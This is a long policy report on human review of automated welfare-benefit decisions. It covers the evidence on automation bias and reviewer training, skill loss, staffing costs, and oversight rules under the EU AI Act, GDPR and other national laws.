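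If reviewers correct half of the software's errors and wrongly change 2% of its correct outputs, review helps only when the software is wrong in more than about 4% of cases. If it is wrong in 2%, the same reviewers raise the error rate to almost 3%. The agency would then make better decisions at lower cost if it left these cases to the software and had some of the staff check random samples and handle appeals.

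But this calculation treats all errors as equally harmful. A wrongful refusal can leave a family without money for food, while a small overpayment may cost the government little. An agency might therefore review every refusal, as Norway does for sickness benefit, even if reviewers wrongly approve some claims. A low average error rate can also hide a high one for a small group, such as people who work irregular hours.

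The software's advantage in predicting outcomes is also weak evidence that it makes better decisions when those depend on more than a prediction. A screener in Pennsylvania may trust the risk score and still decide against an investigation because another one has just ended, and it would be wrong to count that as a human error.

### Evidence that could settle the question

An agency could run a trial to find out whether its reviewers help, randomly assigning cases to software alone or to software with a reviewer. A separate team would then decide a sample of cases from each group again, without seeing the earlier results. The agency would have to correct any mistakes it found before they harmed anyone. If the reviewed cases contained fewer serious errors, the agency could compare that benefit with the cost of the staff. The trial should also include cases that staff decide without software,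 because this older method might be better than both of the others.

When software is rarely wrong, it takes many cases to measure how well reviewers catch its errors in normal work. To estimate the share they catch to within ten percentage points, an agency needs about 100 wrong outputs. If 2% of outputs are wrong, reviewers must handle about 5,000 cases to see that many. Planting 100 known errors in test files would be much quicker. However, reviewers might look more carefully if they knew about the test, and invented errors might be easier to spot than real ones.

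Such trials work best for decisions with a correct answer, such as whether someone's income was below a limit. They are less conclusive for predictions. If an agency investigates a family and no child comes to harm, the risk may have been low from the start or the investigation may have prevented the harm. Experts can judge whether the decision was reasonable, but they may share the reviewers' assumptions and the assumptions built into the software.

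Green and Walter both want evidence that review works, but they place the burden of proof differently. Walter argues that agencies should use human overseers only in cases where overseers have been proven to prevent harm. Read literally, this could allow an agency with no evidence either way to remove its reviewers and keep the software. Under Green's proposal, the agency could not use the software in its officials' decisions until it had shown that both the software and the review worked.

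Green's approach is safer for a new system that can stop someone's income, because the agency can keep deciding cases by hand while it gathers the evidence. But it may delay software that would have made fewer mistakes than the existing staff. For a system already in use, the agency could keep reviewing every refusal during the trial and reduce these checks only if the results supported it.

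## What reviewers must learn and how they keep the skill

An agency that keeps its reviewers can also try to make them better at finding errors. Reviewers need to know the benefit rules and the software's weaknesses, and an ordinary course on using AI teaches little of either. Researchers have tested several ways of training people to catch a machine's mistakes, mostly on students and doctors, with mixed results. The effects of training may also fade if reviewers no longer decide cases themselves.

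### What a reviewer has to know

A reviewer has to know the programme's law well enough to decide the case without the software. An Australian official who knew that benefits depended on income in each fortnight could have seen that an annual income total did not prove a debt.

Reviewers also need to know how the system reaches its output and where it tends to fail. In Michigan, for example, they would have needed to know that MiDAS could not read faxed forms. Learning this takes no programming skill, and a few pages on the system's data, rules and past faults would cover much of it if someone updated them whenever the software changed.

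Basic statistics help reviewers interpret accuracy figures. Suppose 2% of claims are fraudulent, and software flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones. Out of 10,000 claims, it flags 180 fraudulent ones and 490 honest ones. The software classifies about 95% of all claims correctly, but only 27% of the flagged ones are fraudulent. A reviewer who has heard that the system is "95% accurate" might assume that nearly every claim it flags is fraudulent.

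To investigate a case independently, the reviewer needs evidence from outside the software, such as a payslip, the original form or a phone call to the claimant. If the evidence contradicts the output, the reviewer should override it. If the same fault turns up in several cases, the reviewer should also report it to someone who can suspend the rule. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026), a paper on testing how well people work with AI, adds that people must be able to tell which decisions are theirs to make, even when the AI confidently offers to make them.

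*Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) cites four conditions for effective oversight: the reviewer has the power to intervene, knows enough to recognise a problem, is in a fit state to work, and wants to do the job properly. Training mainly helps with the knowledge, and managers have to provide the authority and the time.

Faas and colleagues also asked specialists in psychology and computer science to oversee an AI system that graded student tests. Each had 20 minutes to review 82 answers, about 15 seconds per answer. Participants often tried to check every answer anyway, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for the system's typical weaknesses or concentrate on borderline grades, and they wanted a clearer account of their job. The workshops recorded participants' preferences, which may differ from what catches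 the most errors. But the results suggest that even specialists need training in how to divide their attention.

### General courses on using AI

Gomes argues that a lack of training holds back AI in government more than the technology does. His course at the school of government in Brazil's Federal District is open to any public servant in the district and consists of five four-hour classroom sessions. They cover the basics of AI, prompt writing, the main chatbots, AI's limits and risks, and its use in public service. Gomes tried versions of 12, 16 and 20 hours, and thinks more people would drop out of a longer course because it would compete with their daily work.

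The course suits people who draft documents with AI. A reviewer of benefit decisions would find the session on limits and risks useful, but would still have to learn the benefit rules and the faults of the agency's own system elsewhere.

In the health department's disciplinary unit, many staff wrote legal documents although they had trained in health and had no legal background. Gomes gave them a chatbot loaded with ten legal texts and manuals. They asked it general questions without names or case numbers, then added the facts of the case themselves. This protected confidential data and meant that somebody had to read the file. But staff without legal training may not notice when the chatbot gets the law wrong.

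The economic development unit added what Gomes calls a Triple Review, in which the drafter, the drafter's supervisor and the signing official each check the document. If each independently caught half of the errors, one in eight would remain. In practice, the later reviewers may check less carefully because they trust the earlier ones.

Gomes did not measure how many errors the reviews caught. The health unit's report says that nobody reported problems with AI, but an error that every reviewer missed would not appear in it. Gomes also signed the report himself. His figures on faster processing do not show whether reviewers caught errors either, because a unit can produce more documents without noticing that some are wrong. Outside lawyers could have rechecked a random sample of documents from before and after the course.

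Other governments have published even less about the effects of their training. OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* describes French programmes that teach public servants about AI, particularly managers and human resources staff. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that the US State Department gives new diplomats a module on which AI tools to use and how not to use them. Neither account gives the length of the training or the number of people who have completed it. The trainees in both countries do work that differs greatly from reviewing benefit claims.

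Australia's public service commission tried using AI to write a course on digital skills for leaders. About 60% to 70% of the material was usable. Experts still had to check it, and their time was already the usual bottleneck in producing courses.

A trial with doctors is better evidence of how much a general course can achieve. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all completed 20 hours of training, the same length as the Brazilian course. The training covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the answers critically. In summer 2025 each doctor diagnosed six fictitious patients and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three of the patients.

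The doctors who received advice that included errors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the others. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. Only about 70% of the doctors consulted the chatbot, according to NEJM Clinician, and half of the advice in the group with errors was sound, so the effect on a doctor who read a wrong answer was probably larger than 14 points. The researchers planted the errors themselves, so it matters little that ChatGPT-4o is an old model.

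Doctors in the trial were still easy to mislead after 20 hours of general training that included lessons in critical evaluation. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial cannot show whether the training helped.

A course meant to encourage the use of AI could make reviewers less careful. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with the help of AI suggestions. People were less likely to correct the AI's mistakes if they had more favourable attitudes towards AI or if a correction took extra effort. The experiment did not test whether courses change these attitudes, so an agency should check whether a course has this effect before sending its reviewers on it.

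### Teaching people about the machine's mistakes

In *Automation*, a report for NASA, Skitka describes experiments in which students monitored a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that told them when to respond to gauges and points on a map. Students with the aid responded correctly to about 89 of 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it. But when the aid failed to announce six of these events, the students who relied on it missed 2.4 of the six on average, while those without it missed 0.2. Training therefore has to reduce the errors that the aid causes without losing its benefits.

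In another experiment, 144 students worked alone or in pairs. Skitka told one group that they could check the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, which were always accurate, and told a second group that they must. A third group also learned about automation bias and the errors of omission and commission it causes.

The aid gave six wrong instructions. Students told only that they could check the instructions followed 3.8 of the wrong ones on average, those told they had to check followed 3.3, and those taught about the errors followed 2.6. The training helped, but these students still followed more than 40% of the wrong instructions. It did not help them notice events that the aid had failed to report.

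Neither displaying the word "Verify" beside each instruction nor working in pairs had an effect. The result for pairs suggests that Brazil's three reviewers may catch fewer errors than three independent checks would. However, the second student in each pair also had to do arithmetic problems, and might have helped more without them.

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a review of earlier research, concludes that training or instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This is compatible with Skitka's result if "prevent" means "eliminate". An agency can reasonably hope that training will reduce the number of wrong recommendations its reviewers accept, but it should not plan its staffing as if training will eliminate these errors.

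### Practice on cases known to be wrong

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested whether people learn more from seeing a system fail than from a warning. They trained engineering students to run a spacecraft's simulated life-support system with an aid that detected faults and diagnosed their causes. They warned all the students that the aid could fail. For half of them, it also failed to announce two of the ten faults during practice, and an instructor gave them feedback on the faults they had found.

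The students then worked for 100 minutes. When the aid first missed a fault, 80% of those who had only heard the warning also missed it, compared with 18% of those who had practised. The second time, the figures were 22% and 18%. The first group had apparently learned from one failure on the job what the others had learned from practice, but in a benefits office that failure would harm a claimant.

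The practice did not protect students against a different kind of error. When the aid gave a false diagnosis, 74% of the students accepted it, with no difference between the groups. About a fifth of those who accepted it had looked at all the information they needed to prove it wrong. In an earlier experiment by the same research group, students who practised with false diagnoses checked later diagnoses more carefully but did not watch more closely for faults that the aid had missed.

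Only 23 students completed the experiment, so the exact percentages are uncertain. But the results of the two experiments are consistent, and they suggest that people learn to look for the particular failures they have seen. Reviewers should therefore practise on wrongful refusals, wrongful approvals and problems that the software did not flag.

An agency could build such an exercise from closed cases whose correct outcome it knows. The instructor would mix wrong outputs with correct ones and give reviewers the full files. Reviewers would decide whether to accept each output and write down their evidence. The instructor would then go through the errors the reviewers missed and the correct outputs they changed, and repeat the exercise some months later with new errors.

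The correct outputs matter because suspicious reviewers can wrongly change them. If software is wrong in 10% of cases, and reviewers catch half of the errors but wrongly change 2% of the correct outputs, 6.8% of the final decisions are wrong. Suppose a course makes the reviewers more suspicious, so that they catch 60% of the errors but wrongly change 4% of the correct outputs. The error rate then rises to 7.6%, although a test that counted only the errors caught would show an improvement.

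In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy followed wrong AI advice less often than members of the public did (3.9% versus 9.0%). But they were no better at accepting correct advice, and both groups rejected correct advice more often than they followed wrong advice. The cadets differed from the public in many ways besides their training, so the comparison cannot show what a course would achieve.

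### Judging first and getting feedback

Reviewers can also read the file and record a decision with reasons before they see the software's answer. If the two differ, the reviewer looks for the fact or rule that explains why. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) cites research in which this order reduced over-reliance on AI.

The method takes time because the reviewer has to do the whole case. Suppose an unaided decision takes 30 minutes and an ordinary review takes 10. Deciding every case unaided would triple the time spent, but deciding one in ten this way would raise the average only to 12 minutes. Reviewers would keep practising, and the agency would get a sample of independent decisions. Reviewers might also become more careful with the other nine cases, but that is less certain.

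Explanations from the software are a less reliable remedy for over-reliance. According to *Trusting the Tool*, they can increase it, but they reduce it when checking the output is easier than doing the task without the software. A link to the payslip behind an income figure might help a reviewer more than a well-written paragraph defending the result.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* shows that a warning about a particular case can help people who have already taken a general course. In the trial, 72 doctors who had trained in AI received advice from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, three of them with planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, along with an accuracy rating and a traffic-light colour for each answer. This half scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other. Three other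 language models produced the ratings, so an error that all the models shared could get a green light.

Reviewers could learn about their mistakes from successful appeals. The agency would send each of these appeal decisions to the original reviewer, who would compare it with the file and identify the evidence they had missed. A supervisor would collect recurring errors for the next practice session. None of these experiments tested this method. Bahner's students received feedback on their performance, but it came with the practice failures, so their effects cannot be separated.

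Since appeals rarely reveal wrongful approvals, a reviewer who hears only about successful appeals might learn to approve doubtful claims. The agency can correct for this by also giving reviewers the results of random quality checks.

It is unclear how well these results apply to experienced officials. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias was weaker or absent in studies where experts did tasks from their own field. Many of the studies with strong effects used online workers who had little reason to try hard. Students in a simulator may therefore rely on a machine more than a caseworker would. But caseworkers have backlogs and targets, which could make them less careful than they would be in an experiment.

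### Bainbridge and the loss of practice

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed in her 1983 article "Ironies of Automation" that designers automate the tasks they can and leave the rest to a human operator. The operator no longer practises the automated tasks, but has to monitor the machine, which is tiring, and take over when it fails. Operators therefore need more training than before, even though the machine was meant to reduce the need for them. Bainbridge also saw that the first operators of an automated plant could rely on skills they had learned by running it manually, but later operators would not have those skills.

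Her argument applies only partly to benefits offices. The operator of a reliable plant may go months without intervening, while caseworkers decide exceptions every day and may even get better at them. They are more likely to lose familiarity with ordinary claims. A reviewer who has not decided one for years may find it harder to notice an odd automatic approval, and may never have applied rules that have changed since.

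Automation creates a more obvious problem for beginners, who used to learn on simple claims. An agency can reserve some of these claims for them. Suppose an office automates 60,000 simple claims a year that used to take half an hour each. Giving 5% of them to trainees who take twice as long would require 3,000 hours a year, or about two full-time posts. If the trainees decided without seeing the software's answer, their decisions could also help check the software, although a supervisor would have to determine which answer was right when the two differed.

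Experienced staff are hard to replace because they are less easily misled by a system's mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI system. When the suggestion was correct, inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the images correctly and very experienced ones 82.3%. When it was wrong, the figures fell to 19.8% and 45.5%. Because the two groups did almost equally well when the system was right, a manager who looked only at normal performance would have seen little reason to keep the experienced staff.

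Sinclair (2026), in *Is the NZ government sleepwalking into its own automation scandal?*, argues that civil servants often do not learn from the work when AI systems do, and can lose the ability to make difficult judgements. Her article is an opinion piece and does not measure any loss of skill, but the concern is reasonable for an agency that automates its work while losing its experienced staff.

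### Measured skill loss among doctors

The best-known measurement of deskilling by AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and AI can mark possible growths on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI before and after doctors began using it regularly. According to HMP Global Learning Network, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall was 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

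The study was observational, so something else may have changed between the two periods, such as the patients or the doctors' workload. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, and exposure to AI was still associated with fewer findings. This makes deskilling plausible, but the study cannot prove that AI caused the whole fall.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*. Thirteen Norwegian endoscopists performed colonoscopies first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers measured how often the doctors found a growth of at least 5 millimetres across 5,013 examinations.

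| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they used it, and neither group was significantly worse afterwards. But the study was too small to rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, a fall from 28.3% to about 23% is within the margin of error, and that would be almost as large as the fall in the earlier study. Some of the inexperienced doctors also did very few examinations in the last phase.

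Beginners may even benefit from learning with AI. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that doctors who had trained with AI did better in later examinations, but the study included only six doctors, whose abilities may have differed from the start. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* calls a study by Okumura and colleagues "a reassuring signal". Together, these studies show that deskilling is possible, but not that it always happens.

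These results are a weak guide to what will happen to caseworkers. An endoscopist who uses AI still carries out the whole examination, while a caseworker may stop handling simple claims and so could lose more skill. But a caseworker can look up a forgotten rule, whereas an endoscopist has to spot a growth as it passes across the screen. The caseworkers who told AUTO-WELF's researchers that they were losing their specialist knowledge may well be right, but their impressions don't show how much worse their decisions have become. An agency could measure this by having the same staff decide a set of standard claims by hand before automation and once a year afterwards.

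### The cost of replacing a caseworker

If an agency dismisses a caseworker and later needs a new one, it pays for the recruit's training, their slow early work and the time of the colleague who teaches them. The cost is

$$C = c\,[T+(1-s)R+m]$$

where $c$ is the yearly cost of a post, $T$ the years of training before the recruit handles cases, and $R$ the years they then work at a share $s$ of normal speed. The last term, $m$, is the trainer's time in years.

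Michigan's unemployment agency expected its 2012 layoffs to save about $81,000 a year per post. At that rate, a replacement would cost about $69,000, assuming the recruit trains for six months, works at half speed for another six, and takes up one day a week of an experienced colleague's time during the training. Halving both periods would reduce this to about $34,000. Neither figure includes redundancy pay or recruitment costs. Some of the staff Michigan laid off were temporary, so its experienced specialists may have cost more than the average.

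With the longer training, the agency saves money only if the post stays empty for more than about ten months. A 20-hour AI course would use about $1,000 of an employee's time at the same pay. A retraining budget that covers only such courses would therefore be far too small to replace lost caseworkers.

Finding experienced staff to teach recruits may also be a bigger problem than money. If each recruit needs one day a week of an experienced caseworker's time, training 40 recruits at once would occupy eight caseworkers full time for six months, just when the agency needed them for difficult cases. If only four were available, the agency would have to train the recruits in two groups, and it would take 18 months for all 40 to reach normal speed.

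## Legal duties and staffing practices meant to protect oversight

Laws on automated decisions usually specify what kind of person should oversee the software but let the agency decide how many to employ. An agency can therefore train its reviewers well, give them the power to overrule the software, and still employ too few to examine the cases. Some of these laws also don't cover the simple rule-based systems that make most automated benefit decisions.

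### The European Union's AI Act

The main duties in the EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, apply to high-risk systems. These include AI that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits, or to reduce, withdraw or reclaim those benefits. The Act calls the company that supplies a system its provider, and the organisation that uses it, such as a benefits agency, its deployer.

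The European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, detect malfunctions and remain aware of automation bias. Overseers must also be able to override an output or stop the system. Awareness is a modest goal, since the students in Skitka's experiment who had learned about automation bias still followed many wrong instructions.

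Article 26 requires overseers to have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support" (European Commission, *Article 26*). It does not mention review time, though a claimant could argue that a reviewer with ten seconds per case lacks the necessary support. But an agency could defend a very small team by citing the next paragraph, which preserves the deployer's "freedom to organise its own resources" (activeMind.legal, *Article 26*).

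The Act specifies how many people must check a system's output in only one case. Before anyone acts on a match from remote biometric identification, such as a face picked out of a crowd, two qualified people must confirm it separately, with exceptions for some police and border uses. Legislators were therefore willing to set a staffing requirement where they thought the danger was great enough, but they set none for decisions about benefits.

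Deployers must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it endangers people's rights, they must notify the provider and the regulator and suspend its use (summarised in Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*). Before a public body first uses a high-risk system, it must assess the effects on fundamental rights and describe how human oversight will work. A staffing calculation would fit well in this assessment, but the Act does not require one.

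None of these high-risk duties applies yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them for benefit systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. Systems already in use by then are exempt until their design changes significantly, but public authorities must make these systems comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. An agency that introduces a system in November 2027 could therefore run it for almost three years before the duties apply.

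Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. Providers who follow these standards can presume they comply with the Act. According to the European Parliament's timeline *AI Act* (2025, since updated), the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one standard for high-risk systems, on quality management.

The amendment also weakened a duty that already applied. Since February 2025, Article 4 had required organisations to ensure that staff who work with AI know enough about it. The new version, in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires only measures "to support the development of AI literacy" and does not oblige anyone to guarantee that an individual reaches a specific level. The official reason was that the old duty was a burden, particularly on smaller companies, but that is a weak reason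 to relax it for a national benefits agency. Until Article 26 applies and requires proper training for reviewers of high-risk systems, the weaker duty is the only one in the Act that covers their training.

Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems and that the 2026 changes only bought time. She is right that the changes did little to the oversight duties, since the wording of Articles 14 and 26 stayed the same. But the duties seem too vague about staffing rather than too strict.

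National regulators will enforce the duties, and each country sets its own penalties and decides whether public authorities can be fined. It is unclear how regulators will check that oversight works. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that organisations often assume an organisational chart is enough. A chart may show who is responsible, but a regulator would also need to know how many cases each reviewer handles and how often they change an output. The Commission could ask for this information in the guidelines on Article 26 that the amendment requires it to publish.

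A more serious gap is the Act's definition of AI, which covers software that infers its outputs but excludes software that only follows rules people have written. The definition would probably have excluded both Australia's averaging formula and Michigan's logic trees. An agency could make millions of wrong decisions with such software without having to meet the Act's oversight duties.

### Data protection law

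The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) also covers simple software. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. A national law can authorise such decisions if it includes suitable safeguards, and benefits agencies generally rely on this exception. Finland's Administrative Procedure Act is one such law.

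An agency can also avoid Article 22 by having an official take part in the decision. European regulators have tried to stop agencies from using token reviews for this purpose. Their guidance requires meaningful oversight by someone who considers all the relevant data and has the authority and competence to change the decision. Such a review would take more than a few seconds, but the guidance sets no minimum time.

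Amsterdam's appeal court found no meaningful human input in Uber's software-assisted dismissals of drivers, partly because the Uber employees involved did not necessarily know enough to influence the outcome, according to Computer Weekly's *Everything, everywhere, all at once*. In 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies on it heavily. By the same reasoning, a risk score that benefits officials almost always follow might count as an automated decision, even if an official signs every decision.

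Data protection authorities can enforce the GDPR against public bodies. Sweden's social insurance agency suspended its fraud model after the national authority intervened. But Article 22 of the GDPR mainly protects individuals, and claimants are unlikely to invoke it if they do not know that software made the decision.

Britain replaced its version of Article 22 with looser rules in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, which took effect for automated decisions in February 2026. Organisations can now generally make significant decisions by software alone if they tell the people affected and let them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity. Decisions about disability benefits would usually fall under these limits, but decisions based only on income might not.

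A decision now counts as solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement", and a minister can make regulations on what this phrase covers. An opinion piece in Computer Weekly warned in early 2025, when the law was still a bill, that a minister could use this power to accept superficial approval by people without the time or training to judge. A minister could equally use the power to demand more, for instance by requiring reviewers to read the claimant's evidence. The final Act gives people a way to challenge decisions, although the piece claimed they would have none.

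The British benefits department uses a tool that matches people who claim a sickness benefit, Employment and Support Allowance, to medical profiles. An official then reviews each case, but the department's own risk assessment acknowledged that officials might simply accept the tool's suggestion. If most of them did, their reviews might not count as meaningful involvement. To determine this, the data protection regulator would need to see records of how often officials disagree with the tool and how long their reviews take.

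### Canada, the United States and New Zealand

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in force since 2019, covers federal systems that assist or replace an official's judgement, including rule-based ones. Before using such a system, a department completes a questionnaire that assigns it one of four impact levels. At the two higher levels, a person must make the final decision. Staff must also complete training on the system, and the department needs a contingency plan in case the system becomes unavailable. The directive comes closer than the European rules to protecting an agency's ability to work without its software, but it does not specify how many people the plan requires. The Treasury Board, the committee of ministers that manages the federal administration, oversees compliance. No independent regulator can fine a department that breaks the directive.

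An April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI in US federal agencies, meaning AI that serves as a principal basis for decisions with significant effects, such as those on access to government services. Agencies must test the AI, train its operators, ensure that people can intervene, and offer those affected a human review or appeal. An agency that cannot meet these requirements must stop using the system unless its own chief AI officer grants a waiver. Agencies had a year to comply.

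The memorandum has two large gaps in its coverage of benefits decisions. Like the EU's Act, it excludes software that only follows rules people have written. It also covers only federal agencies, while states decide most claims for food assistance and unemployment benefit. States have some rules of their own, such as Michigan's ban on fraud findings without human verification. *Rethinking the Loop* (Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban, 2025) adds that Colorado requires meaningful human review when agencies make significant decisions with facial recognition. It also cites a Connecticut right to avoid solely automated decisions, but that right covers decisions by businesses, not state agencies.

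The US Constitution offers broader protection, generally entitling people who lose a benefit to notice, an explanation and a hearing before a human officer. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban warn that these officers often defer to the software and that claimants seldom have a lawyer. A hearing also comes after the original decision, so it cannot replace the staff who might have prevented the mistake.

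New Zealand moved towards more automation in late May 2026, when Parliament passed the Social Security Modernisation Bill under urgency, a procedure that shortens debate. The Public Service Association (PSA, 2026) says the law makes automated decisions on welfare benefits possible. Its statement mentions no duty to employ or train reviewers, but the union opposed the law and had little reason to describe its safeguards. Claimants can challenge benefit decisions through the ministry's review process and then before an appeal authority.

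| Rule | Competence or training | Authority to intervene | Review time | Number of benefit reviewers | Main enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, from December 2027 | Required | Required | Not specified | Not specified | National regulators |
| GDPR | Competence, through guidance | Through guidance | Not specified | Not specified | Data protection authorities |
| Britain's 2025 Act | Implied by "meaningful" involvement | Implied by "meaningful" involvement | Not specified | Not specified | Data protection regulator |
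| Canada's directive | Training required at higher impact levels | A person decides at higher impact levels | Not specified | Not specified | Treasury Board |
| US federal memorandum | Training required | Required | Not specified | Not specified | Agencies, reporting to the budget office |

An agency could comply on paper with any of the rules in the table and still cut its reviewers' time from 30 minutes a case to four. Green's objection that a promise of human oversight can make a bad system look acceptable would then apply. Protecting the number of reviewers and their time per case therefore depends mostly on how agencies plan, budget and buy software.

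### Oversight at every stage

Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban wrote their report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American nonprofit, and the Benefits Tech Advocacy Hub, a network of claimants' advocates. They think oversight is too narrow if a person only approves or rejects each output at the end of the process. They want people to have a say when an agency decides whether it needs AI, buys the system, tests it, approves it, runs it and retires it.

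Claimants, their advocates, the staff who use the system, and its developers would all take part. Claimants can recognise some errors that staff cannot, such as a record that belongs to someone else. The report recommends paying them for their time, without counting the money against their benefits, and giving them formal powers to obtain information from the agency and its contractors.

Staff with authority over the system would also watch for patterns. If a tool regularly underestimates how much home care people with cerebral palsy need, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban want senior staff to correct the tool itself instead of leaving caseworkers to correct each result by hand. They also suggest investigating any sudden drop in overrides, which could mean either that the software has improved or that reviewers have stopped checking.

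The main advantage of reviewing a system at the design stage is that it can catch a bad rule before it is applied to anyone. A lawyer who examined Robodebt at that point could have pointed out that income averaging did not comply with the law.

The proposal is based on expert judgement, a workshop and earlier research. Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban acknowledge that little is known about what oversight should look like in practice, and they don't compare agencies that followed their advice with agencies that didn't. But their advice on resources is more specific than the laws. They recommend that staff numbers and review time grow with the caseload, and that agencies be extremely cautious about adopting AI if they lack the people to oversee it for as long as it runs.

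### Consulting the staff

Unions want a say before governments decide which jobs software will replace. The PSA says it welcomes AI that makes public servants more productive, but wants the government to slow down, train its workforce and stop using AI as a reason to cut jobs. It cites the Maxim Institute, a conservative think tank, which recommends that AI support rather than replace human judgement in decisions that affect people's rights. This agreement is some evidence that the concern goes beyond defending union members' jobs.

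In Otto and Donaghy's survey of British managers, 66% wanted to be more involved in how their department adopts AI. AUTO-WELF found that caseworkers in eight European countries rarely helped design the systems they used, and it recommends requiring agencies to include them.

European law will require less than this. Once the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, employers will have to inform affected workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system, as Taylor Wessing notes. They will not have to negotiate or change their plans. The duty applies to workers who are themselves subject to the system, such as those whose tasks it assigns, so it may not cover a caseworker whose claimants it scores.

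Consulting caseworkers is cheap compared with most ways of protecting oversight. If 50 caseworkers each spent two days listing cases the software might get wrong, the work would take about 800 hours and cost around $53,000, assuming each post costs $80,000 a year and provides 1,200 productive hours. The agency could then test their list on old files.

Staff have an interest in arguing that software cannot do their jobs, and they may be wrong about which cases need judgement. But they know things that managers and developers may not, such as which forms arrive by fax. The agency can reduce the conflict of interest by asking staff for specific examples it can check and by negotiating job cuts separately.

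### Cutting posts after measuring the savings

Otto and Donaghy argue that, in the short term, a government automating its work can protect any two of cost, quality and the range of services only at the expense of the third. They recommend spending more at first and cutting costs once the new systems are stable, because productivity usually dips while staff learn new ways of working. They do not measure this dip in British departments, and a union with members' jobs at stake supported their work. But they accept that staff waste too much time on tasks that software could do.

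Britain's National Audit Office gave the tax authority similar advice in 2024. Indiana promised in 2006 to expand its new welfare system only after each phase had succeeded, but went ahead despite immediate problems. When an agency makes such a promise, someone outside the project needs to decide whether each phase has succeeded.

Measuring the workload before cutting staff costs money if the staffing forecast was right, but it can save money if the forecast was too low. For example, an agency with 500 caseworkers, each costing $80,000 a year, might expect to need only 400 after automation but turn out to need 455. If it cuts to 400 at once and covers the shortage with overtime at one and a half times normal pay, it spends as much as it would on 482.5 posts. If it instead keeps all 500 for three months while it measures the workload, then cuts to 455, it spends $350,000 more during those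 months but saves $2.2 million a year afterwards.

If the forecast was correct, however, the three months cost $2 million with no benefit. Over three years, measuring first saves money on average if the chance of such a shortfall is above about 26%, or above about 73% if the agency takes a full year to measure. The financial case for a short test is therefore good, and much stronger than the case for a long delay. Overtime might not cover the whole shortage, in which case the harm from late decisions would strengthen the case for measuring first.

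A short test can also miss work that appears only at certain times of year, and appeals, which can take months to arrive. To allow for this, the agency could cut some posts after three months and the rest after a year.

### Paying for review and sampling

Agencies often pay for a new system from a project budget that ends at launch, but the system needs reviewers for as long as it runs. If an agency includes the reviewers' pay in the system's yearly running costs, along with the software licence, it can see the cost of oversight before deciding whether to automate.

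Under the staffing formula's illustrative figures, a million automated decisions a year require 58 people for flagged cases, appeals and sampling. At $80,000 each, they cost about $4.6 million a year, or $4.64 per decision. If deciding a case by hand takes half an hour, the software replaces the work of about 417 people, and oversight costs 14% of the $33 million saved. If it takes only ten minutes, oversight costs about 42% of the savings. The true shares would be somewhat lower, because the agency would have to handle some appeals even without the software.

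Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban expect oversight costs to offset some of the hoped-for gains. These figures are consistent with that, but they are also evidence that many systems could still save money after paying for proper review. An agency has good reason not to buy a system that is worthwhile only without reviewers.

A permanent budget does not guarantee that reviewers will have an effect, though. Reviewers at the US Board of Veterans' Appeals had little, apparently because stricter reviews would have lowered the accuracy rate that the Board itself reported.

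Independent sampling is meant to avoid this. American states regularly recheck random samples of food assistance cases, federal staff recheck some of these, and the federal government can penalise states with high error rates. But in 2017 Virginia and Wisconsin each paid about $7 million to settle allegations that they had biased their reviews to report fewer errors. Penalties can motivate a state to improve its decisions, but also to hide its mistakes, so the people who do the sampling should not report to the managers whose work they check.

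Sampling is inexpensive. Rechecking a sample of 5,000 decisions a year, at one hour each, takes about four people and costs roughly $330,000. For an agency that makes a million decisions a year, this is about 33 cents per decision.

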